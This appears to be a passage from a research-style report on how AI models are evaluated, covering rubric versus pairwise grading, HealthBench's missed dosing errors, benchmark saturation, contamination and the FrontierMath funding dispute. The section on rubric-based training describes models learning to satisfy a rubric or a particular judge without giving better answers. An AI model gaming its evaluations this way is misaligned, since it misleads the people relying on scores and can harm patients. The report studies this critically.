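Claude's excellent answers were about twice as long as its intermediate ones. A program that simply picked the longer answer in each pair would have chosen the one intended to be better 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

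In a follow-up experiment, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. This time, the researchers kept the excellent answer but had Claude write a new version of the weaker one that was longer. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now they preferred it only 43.7% of the time. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that length adds *L* points when it favours the excellent answer and subtracts *L* when it favours the other, while all other differences add *Q* points:

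before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*. If the two answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time (confidence interval 51% to 63%). That is not clearly better than the rubrics' 54.2%, which may also include some reward for length. But the calculation may underestimate the lawyers, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis and deserved some of their new support.

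The most senior lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the answer intended to be better in about 56% of comparisons, against 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that senior lawyers don't share Claude's idea of excellent work.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

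Harvey's rubrics mostly check whether an answer covers the necessary points. Some have more than 20 criteria, but one has only two. Answers by the same strong model will often all cover a point or all miss it. The better and the weaker answer earned the same points in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. The rubrics might do better at separating a competent memo from an incompetent one.

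The experiment also varied all six qualities together, which favors judging by overall impression. In practice, one memo may be more precise and another more complete, and a rubric can show that trade-off. When the researchers later tested answers with mixed strengths, comparisons still beat rubrics by 13 points, but the judge was GPT-5.4 rather than a lawyer.

All eight model judges that the researchers tried did better with comparisons. These five give an idea of the range:

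| Judge | Matches the intended order: rubric | Matches the intended order: comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.6% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89% doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers. An earlier Claude model wrote the answers, so the two models may have similar standards for a good answer, and judging by length alone would have given a nearly perfect score.

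The penalties made GPT-5.4's rubric scores worse than chance. It deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent answers and only 1.9 from intermediate ones, perhaps because a longer answer contains more to object to. When the researchers ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of the tasks, up from 37%. A benchmark maker could find and fix this fault only because the rubric recorded the points separately.

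Snorkel sells evaluation data and Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, and each has an employee among the paper's authors. Snorkel benefits from expert grading in general, so it has no obvious reason to prefer one method. But Snorkel's summary recommends preferences as the more reliable and cheaper signal without mentioning length, which makes the result sound more settled than it is. The paper reports the length experiment in detail, and the researchers published their data.

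### What essay marking can teach

Schools and universities faced this choice long before AI. Education researchers call marking with a rubric analytic scoring and marking by overall judgement holistic scoring. Rubrics tend to make marking more consistent. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each script with a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average. In another mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one. Rubrics help most when they are specific to the task and the markers have training or sample answers.

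Even with a rubric, markers may not judge each criterion separately. *JudgmentBench* describes halo effects in its research review, where a marker's general impression of a text influences the points they give for individual criteria. For example, someone who admires an essay's style may find its evidence more convincing. Some markers are also still stricter than others, or interpret the same criterion differently.

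In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Later research found that pairwise comparison of essays can produce very consistent rankings and takes less mental effort than scoring them.

A rubric can also penalise a good answer for taking an unexpected route. Nagl gives the example of an exam with two questions, in which the second arises only if the answer to the first is yes. If the first carries four points and the second six, a student who makes a sound case for "no" can earn only four points out of ten, despite having finished the problem. If the examiner counts only the first question, the student gets full marks for less work. A model judge that follows the points scheme literally can't weigh the whole answer as a good examiner can.

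Exam candidates need to know whether they passed and why, so a ranking isn't enough. Nagl therefore favours rubrics for exams and considers pairwise comparison better suited to leaderboards. A benchmark can omit a pass mark if it only ranks models, but not if a hospital will use it to choose a medical assistant.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each one. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 considers one criterion at a time and decides whether the model's answer meets it. A criterion with negative points describes something harmful or unhelpful, so an answer that meets it loses points. The score is:

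score = points earned / total of the positive points available

A conversation in Farrow and colleagues' sample has about 11 criteria, so testing one model on all 5,000 conversations takes about 57,000 verdicts. A physician who spent 30 seconds on each verdict would need nearly 480 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported at HealthBench's launch that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts and found that they split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so guessing at that rate would produce 65% agreement. Together, these figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.37, about the same as the estimate for GDPval's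 pairwise grading, so asking experts about one criterion at a time evidently doesn't guarantee agreement.

OpenAI used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, to measure GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians. A grader who marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found 0.707 in an independent check. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculates that physicians score only 0.672 against one another.

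These checks cover only 34 general criteria that recur in many conversations. In the 3,474 conversations used for *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. On criteria like these, another judge, Gemma-4-31B, was more lenient than GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* warns against comparing scores from different judges.

Small disagreements over individual criteria can also add up to a large difference in an answer's total score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians checked the same answers against the same rubrics. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, but their total scores for an answer differed by 23.5 percentage points on average. The score for any one answer is therefore only a rough guide, though averaging over many conversations makes a model's overall score much steadier.

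### HealthBench Professional

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench Professional, which tests work for clinicians instead of mainly advice for patients. It has 525 tasks, such as writing medical notes and reasoning about a diagnosis. In about a third of them, physicians deliberately tried to make a model fail. OpenAI kept the physician-written rubrics but replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Farrow and colleagues count only about two criteria per task.

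Hicks and colleagues also had physicians answer every task in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than the physicians and every other model. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style, though specific criteria leave less room for that than an overall preference would. The more serious concern is that rubrics with so few criteria may miss mistakes.

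### A good answer with a fatal error

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks what she should know about her new methotrexate tablets. Patients take this drug once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. A model writes a clear, friendly answer that covers nearly everything but tells her to take a dose every morning. An invented rubric in HealthBench's style might score it like this:

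| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends regular blood tests | 8 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent attention | 7 | 7 |
| Warns about pregnancy | 6 | 6 |
| Explains that the drug takes weeks to work | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about other medicines | 5 | 0 |
| Advises her to limit alcohol | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 30 |

The answer scores 30/35, or 86%. The physician who wrote the rubric may have thought the weekly dose too obvious to list. But even with a criterion that deducted the maximum 10 points for daily dosing, the answer would have scored 20/35, or 57%, because adding up points lets good advice about alcohol offset advice that could kill the patient.

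| Method | Grader notices the daily dose | Grader misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric that doesn't mention dosing | 86% | 86% |
| Rubric with a 10-point penalty for daily dosing | 57% | 86% |
| Rubric that gives zero for daily dosing | 0% | 86% |
| Overall mark | Fail | High mark |
| Comparison with a brief but safe answer | Loses | Probably wins |

A physician who gives an overall mark can fail an answer for a dosing error she hadn't anticipated. But she has to notice the error, and a rubric that mentions dosing would prompt her to check the dose.

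### Planted errors

Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each o3 answer, then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and judge.

| | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

In one example, an answer recommends a hundred times the safe dose and gets the same score as it did without the error. Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and about 80% of their verdicts were that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

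HealthBench's rubrics caught the errors that physicians could predict. Altering an answer to tell a patient to wait when she needed care lowered its score in 73% of cases, while altering it to give a wrong dose lowered the score in only 20% and raised it in 12%. Physicians would readily think to include urgency in a rubric, but they can't list every wrong number a model might write.

The study doesn't show that overall judgement would have done better, because no physician gave the same answers an overall grade. The clinical reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so they didn't have to find the mistake. Farrow and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which model judges missed the drop in quality from planted flaws more than half the time. A fair test would give physicians the answers without highlighting, with half using the rubric and half giving an overall grade.

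Rubrics make a grader's own knowledge less important. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found large differences between weak and strong model judges when the criteria were general, and smaller differences when the criteria included specific facts. For example, if the rubric specifies that methotrexate is taken "once a week", even a judge with no knowledge of the drug can catch an answer that gives the wrong schedule.

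### Combining the two

Some evaluators already treat certain faults as fatal. FrontierCode, for example, does this with its essential conditions. Nagl proposes that examiners define such errors before marking. They could also reserve up to a tenth of the points for an overall judgement, if they explain it in writing. This would let an examiner reward an unforeseen solution, but that share is too small to fail the methotrexate answer, so the list of fatal errors would still have to be right.

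A fact check could catch errors that the checklist doesn't cover. Farrow and colleagues had a model search the web for evidence on each claim in 380 altered answers that the rubric had failed to penalise. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes. For now, physicians can use such a tool to choose which sentences to read first, but its flags are too unreliable to use for scoring.

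*JudgmentBench* suggests giving graders a rubric as a guide while they compare two answers. The evidence for this is mixed. Nagl cites a study of four American law exams in which GPT-5's grades tracked the professors' grades closely when the model had their rubrics. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubrics worked no better.

### When the rubric becomes the training target

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Software tests can score code, and rubrics extend the method to medical advice and other work without a single correct answer. Farrow and colleagues report that two projects raised HealthBench scores by training with rubrics.

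Some of that gain may be real, since a model that learns to ask about other medicines gives better advice. But training also makes a rubric's omissions more harmful. The daily and weekly versions of the methotrexate answer both score 86%, so training does not reward correcting the dose, but adding a question about other medicines would raise the score to 100%. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubrics made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

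The score then becomes weaker evidence of medical skill, even if the model never saw the test's own rubrics. Physicians who write rubrics tend to ask for similar things, and a model can learn to supply them. It may also learn what a particular judge tends to reward. In Nagl's earlier work, prompts tuned on a strict judge of legal answers worked less well with other judges than prompts tuned on a lenient one.

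Overall preferences have the same problem, since developers have trained chatbots on them for years. A model trained on the preferences of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* would probably learn to write longer memos.

An evaluator can check for this by having physicians who haven't seen the rubric compare a model's answers from before and after training. If the rubric score has risen by 20 points but the physicians don't prefer the new answers, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without giving better medical answers.

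## Whether hidden tasks stay useful longer

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric it has never seen, so secrecy can't guarantee that a benchmark's scores stay informative. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to show much. Secrecy helps prevent inflated scores, but a benchmark stops being useful for comparison when the best models all do equally well on it, whether or not their scores are inflated.

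### How the study measured saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the scores are bunched well below that maximum, because better models may later score clearly higher.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a gap:

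R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the standard error, the index is about 0.02. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

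The count of 29 depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. A standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its own square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. They therefore treated the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, as about 22. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, the standard error came to 3.4 points, and the index was 0.92. With all 500 problems in the formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the researchers would call low. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

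The index also can't distinguish a benchmark that models have nearly solved from one on which scores have stopped improving, because it treats the best score so far as the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models score only about 79%.

### Age, size and secrecy

The researchers found that age and the number of test items predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend alone could be due to chance, though the effect of age was clearer in a regression that included several properties.

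The effect of size is partly built into the index, whose formula would produce some of it whatever the data looked like. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.89 for a benchmark with 100 items and 0.32 for one with 10,000. The advice to write larger tests is still sound, because more items make it easier to tell models apart.

The finding about secrecy comes from comparing 56 public benchmarks with four private ones. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all fall outside that group about 6% of the time. The researchers compared index values, which is more sensitive than counting saturated benchmarks, but with four private values they could have detected only a very large difference.

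The paper reasonably advises benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone. Akhtar and Reuel's conference slides, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), go too far when they list private test sets under "myth busting" and claim "no protective effect" once the general character of the questions is known. The study didn't detect an effect, but it could easily have missed one.

### A private test that lasted 14 months

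Contamination and saturation can each occur without the other. If one company trains on a leaked test and its rivals don't, its model may lead by 25 points, and the benchmark will seem to separate models well. If every company's model has learned the material, all the models will score near 100% even on a test that nobody has leaked.

Something close to the second case happened to FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the problem writers were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each condensed a few weeks of research into a single problem. Epoch published two of the 50 problems and kept the rest private. When it released the benchmark in July 2025, it warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

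| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | revised |

Astra also solved the only problem no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in a test that Epoch ran itself, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

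The revision explains some of the jump in the middle of the table. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so up to 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If no model could get credit for any of those, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% on the sound problems. But under the same assumption, the best score in July 2025 would rise only from 5% to about 8%, so most of the overall improvement remains.

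A leak is a poor explanation too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20 from everyone. If that access had given OpenAI's models a large advantage, they should have done better on the 28, but they did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a difference Epoch doesn't consider statistically significant.

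The withheld problems may have been easier, in which case OpenAI's access could still have helped somewhat on the others. On the lower tiers, where Epoch withheld only some of the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, though that could also be chance. The later scores are less ambiguous. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision, so it missed at most one of those Epoch had withheld. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly as high, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access.

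The models appear to have mastered the test. It stayed useful for no more than 14 months, even though it was secret. But the secrecy made the result believable, because on a public test nobody could have ruled out that the models had read the solutions.

How long a benchmark lasts depends mostly on how hard it is for the models of its time. Astra solved only 3% of the open Erdős problems in Epoch's newer benchmark, even though those problems are public. But a very hard test can't separate models at first, because nearly all of them fail it. At launch, Tier 4's saturation index would have been about 0.7 or higher, whatever the fifth-best model had scored.

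### Do tests written by experts last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues report a more encouraging result for expert-written benchmarks, which they found less saturated than other benchmarks of comparable age. They mention ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that had stayed useful for years. In the abstract, they present expert curation as a reason benchmarks resist saturation.

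The evidence that expert-written benchmarks stay useful longer is weaker than the abstract implies. Benchmarks written by crowdworkers, who usually need no special training, were older on average, so they had more time to lose their usefulness. The researchers acknowledge that this age difference could still account for the apparent benefit of expertise. Comparing benchmarks of similar age helps, but dividing 60 benchmarks by both age and authorship leaves few in each group.

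There are also clear exceptions. The researchers classify MATH-500 as expert-written, and its index is 0.92. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also expert-written, and the scores they list for it give an index of about 0.80. ARC-AGI's makers have since moved on to a third version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on that version with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

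Experts probably help where they can write harder questions than crowdworkers can. Harder questions would slow saturation, but the advantage would last only until models caught up. The study classified benchmarks by who wrote the questions, so it offers no evidence on whether expert grading makes a benchmark last longer.

### Five kinds of contamination

Mastery wears out a private test honestly, but some private tests also give misleading scores. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by what information reaches the model:

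| Kind | What the model has encountered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in its original words or others | A web page in the training data contains a reworded exam question |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | An unpublished genetics question is based on a published case report |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known later | A model has to predict which gene causes a disease, but its training data includes the discovery |
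| Distributional | Many items of the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web access finds a page with the solution |

OpenAI was looking for direct contamination when it tested models for memorization of SWE-bench. Such contamination can be hard to find even when the training text is available. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a paper presenting a tool for searching huge text collections, lists 36 test items that an exact search missed but an inexact search flagged. One of the confirmed cases concerns the difference between direct and alternating current.

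Holding a test back keeps its items out of the training data, but the other four kinds of contamination can happen without a leak. A model can learn the answer to the genetics question from the case report even if the question stays private. Removing published sources doesn't help if the answer only became known later. Writing a new question about something still unknown prevents that, but the question may follow an old template. Even a test that avoids all these problems can fail if the model finds the answer while taking it.

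Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set closes only the first of the five routes, direct contamination. For contamination through training, this is true by definition, because they classify a case as direct if keeping the test private would have prevented it. Their taxonomy doesn't include an estimate of how much direct contamination inflates real scores, so it could account for most of the inflation or very little of it.

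The claim that hidden tasks stay useful longer is too strong for answers a model finds during a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that only mention a benchmark, pages that contain the context of a question, and pages that contain the answer. If nobody has posted the benchmark's answer key, a model can't find it online, but it may still find the answer somewhere else or in files that the testers left within its reach.

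The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders read 29 evaluation documents and record how well each one reported eight things, including its protection against each kind of contamination. Agreement between the readers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. It was zero for derivative and distributional contamination because hardly any document mentioned them. But the readers also disagreed about when acquired contamination could apply, which is a problem with the definition. None of the 38 documents in the wider sample addressed all five kinds of contamination.

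### What an expert's own work protects against

Privately written tasks can offer more protection than a secret collection of published material. If an urgent care manager bases a GDPval task on an unpublished schedule from her own job, a model can't have learned the answer from that schedule. This avoids derivative contamination, provided the expert's work really was private. A task that a lawyer bases on a brief she filed in a public court case has much less protection.

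Experts can also be wrong about what is public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. This broke no rule, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may look up mathematical papers, but it meant the problem tested something easier than its author had planned.

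The risk of temporal contamination depends on the task. The clinic schedule has no later outcome that could enter a model's training data. But if a financial analyst asks which of two companies will earn more next year, newspapers will eventually print the answer, even if she keeps the question private. The benchmark's makers would have to retire the question when the results come out, or test only models trained before then.

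Private authorship protects least against distributional contamination. Clinic schedules everywhere have shifts, leave requests and rest rules, so a developer can train its model on thousands of them. Some of this training teaches the model to schedule staff, which is what the test is meant to measure. The training becomes contamination when the model learns habits that work only on tasks in the benchmark's format. Publishing sample tasks makes this easier because developers can copy their format.

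Original tasks also reduce the risk that a model will find the answer during a test, since no solution has been published. That protection ends if someone posts the task and its solution online.

### Sending the questions to the developer

Anyone who tests a commercial model on secret questions over the internet must send those questions to the model's developer or to a partner that runs the model on its servers. First Proof's organisers accepted this risk when they tried their unpublished questions on ChatGPT and Gemini.

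An evaluator can sometimes keep questions off the developer's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes testing DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that anyone can download, through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security". On public benchmarks, the model did equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers instead of all 290, which makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as large. This method also doesn't work for models that only their developers offer, unless the evaluator has a technical way to protect the questions.

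The servers receive the questions but not the reference answers, so less is leaked than if the answer key were published. A developer could still exploit the leak, for example by paying specialists to solve the questions, and the evaluator would have no direct way of knowing.

Repeated testing can also inflate scores, even if no one has read the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with an even chance of solving any problem on a 48-problem test. On average they score 50%, but the luckiest will typically score about 63%. If the developer sees all the scores and releases that version, its published result is about 13 points too high. The test's owner therefore needs to limit how often each developer can test models, or use a second set of problems for the final score.

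### New copies of old tests

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a new version of a public test and see whether scores fall. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models that did well on word problems often failed when names or numbers were changed or an irrelevant clause was added. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a fairly small model on reworded test items and raised its scores to the level of GPT-4, then a leading model. Together with the drop of up to 13% on the new copy of GSM8K, these results showed that contamination could matter a great deal, but the models are now far out of date, so the results can't show how much contamination inflates scores today.

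OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Published descriptions of the old flaws could have given the model a large advantage. But the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop.

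An older model can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that one model finished its training before the public test came out and another finished long afterwards:

| | Public test | New copy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Newer model | 95% | 70% | 25 |

The older model can't have been trained on the public test, so its five-point drop suggests that the new copy is slightly harder. Contamination is the likely cause of the remaining 20 or so points of the newer model's drop. This estimate is rough, because a change that makes a test slightly harder for a weak model may make it much harder for a strong one, or the other way round.

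Benchmark makers can avoid this difficulty by having experts write all the tasks first and then choosing at random which half to publish. The halves will differ in difficulty only by chance, so a large gap in favour of the published half would point to contamination. This method requires many tasks, because with only 24 in each half and scores around 50%, the gap would have to approach 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a large benchmark of this kind would miss distributional contamination, because practice on the published half can raise scores on both halves, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

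## Letting outsiders check a private benchmark

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret hides them from developers who might train on them, but also from people who might correct them. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mostly private mathematics benchmark. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch had completed most of the collection by February 2025, so faulty problems had probably affected published scores for more than a year. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order.

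Outsiders could hardly have found these errors, because they had never seen the problems. By contrast, SWE-bench Pro's main tasks are public, and an outsider described serious faults in the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Suppose a private benchmark of legal memos puts company A's model ten points ahead of company B's. A's model may write better memos, the graders may have recognised its style and liked it, or the firm that runs the benchmark may have sold A training data that resembles the test. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell what explains the gap, and can't ask other lawyers to regrade the memos.

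Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards, which use unpublished tasks. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the test and the training data may share patterns, which would favour Scale's customers. They don't show that this has happened, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

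### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owned its problems and could read most of the solutions while its own models competed on it. The public learned this in stages:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announces FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model, with a score of about 25%. Epoch's paper now thanks OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" |
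| January 2025 | After a complaint on the forum LessWrong, Epoch confirms that OpenAI has most of the problems and solutions |

The complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, was partly about the mathematicians who had written the problems, more than 60 of them according to The Decoder. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editors. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would receive the answers.

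In a reply on LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called the delay in disclosing OpenAI's funding and access a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing them until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that the contract never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch had told some of them this, but had not named the company.

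Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing, although one of the contributors doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. A developer with its own copy can test dozens of small experimental models and use whichever methods score best to develop its model, which rivals without a copy can't do.

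No independent party had confirmed o3's score either. Besiroglu mentioned a held-out set that would let Epoch verify results, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that the set was still under development. He personally believed the score was legitimate. In its formal statement, Epoch then described a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

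Ownership terms limit outside checks even more than secrecy does. According to the same statement, Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else. An independent mathematician who wants to check those problems for errors therefore needs OpenAI's consent, even though the benchmark ranks OpenAI's own models.

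Epoch had approached several possible funders before it chose OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong estimated the cost of the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, which is little for a leading AI company but a lot for most research groups. Conflicts like this will probably recur, because the companies that can most easily pay for difficult benchmarks are the ones whose models are tested on them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now openly states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. The corrected version has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Later results gave no sign that OpenAI's access had helped, but Epoch could check this only because it had withheld some problems from OpenAI, its sponsor.

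### Secret questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. They define the content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is a description of the ability the benchmark measures, with evidence that the scores measure it.

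The main precedent for private benchmarks is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential and supervises the candidates. But it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades, and outside specialists review the test. A university can therefore judge whether the scores are useful without seeing the current questions.

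AI benchmarks rarely come with this kind of evidence. To provide it for GDPval, OpenAI would have to show that models with higher scores also do better work for real employers. METR's study of maintainers checked SWE-bench Verified in this way and found that the scores overstated how much of the code was usable.

Testing a commercial AI model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government institute with no product of its own to favour, avoids this in its face recognition tests by having companies submit their algorithms. NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test is over, and publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

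Developers of leading AI models seldom agree to such an arrangement because they would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy could run the model or study how it works.

Truong and colleagues count the scoring method as content, which they would hide, but elsewhere in the paper they want benchmark makers to publish scoring criteria and explain how they arrive at scores. For benchmarks with human graders, the scoring method should count as design and be published, because without knowing it a reader could not tell whether a GDPval score includes ties.

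Truong and colleagues base their case for hiding the method on economics. Suppose a benchmark grades memos for accuracy and layout. If developers know that layout counts for 80% of the score, they will work mainly on layout. If they know only that a coin toss will decide whether accuracy or layout counts for 80%, a cautious developer will work on both. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer and colleagues in which this kind of uncertainty can work better than any open scoring rule if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does. They also cite work in which secrecy backfires. In the memo example, the secrecy need only be temporary, because the tester can announce both possible weightings in advance and reveal the result of the coin toss with the scores.

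Publishing the design would not have exposed FrontierMath's errors, however, because they were in the problems and answers. Somebody independent has to read those.

Some researchers would give up secrecy altogether and deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, publishes nearly all its prompts, answers and scoring programs, so anyone can repeat its evaluations.

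*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that proprietary evaluations limit access and depend on their owners' goodwill. It proposes proctored testing, in which the research community keeps a stock of sealed questions, runs the models under supervision and publishes the questions later. First Proof already works much like this, but it needs new problems for every round. Even under supervision, the questions reach the developer's servers if the model runs there.

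### How the double-blind pilot worked

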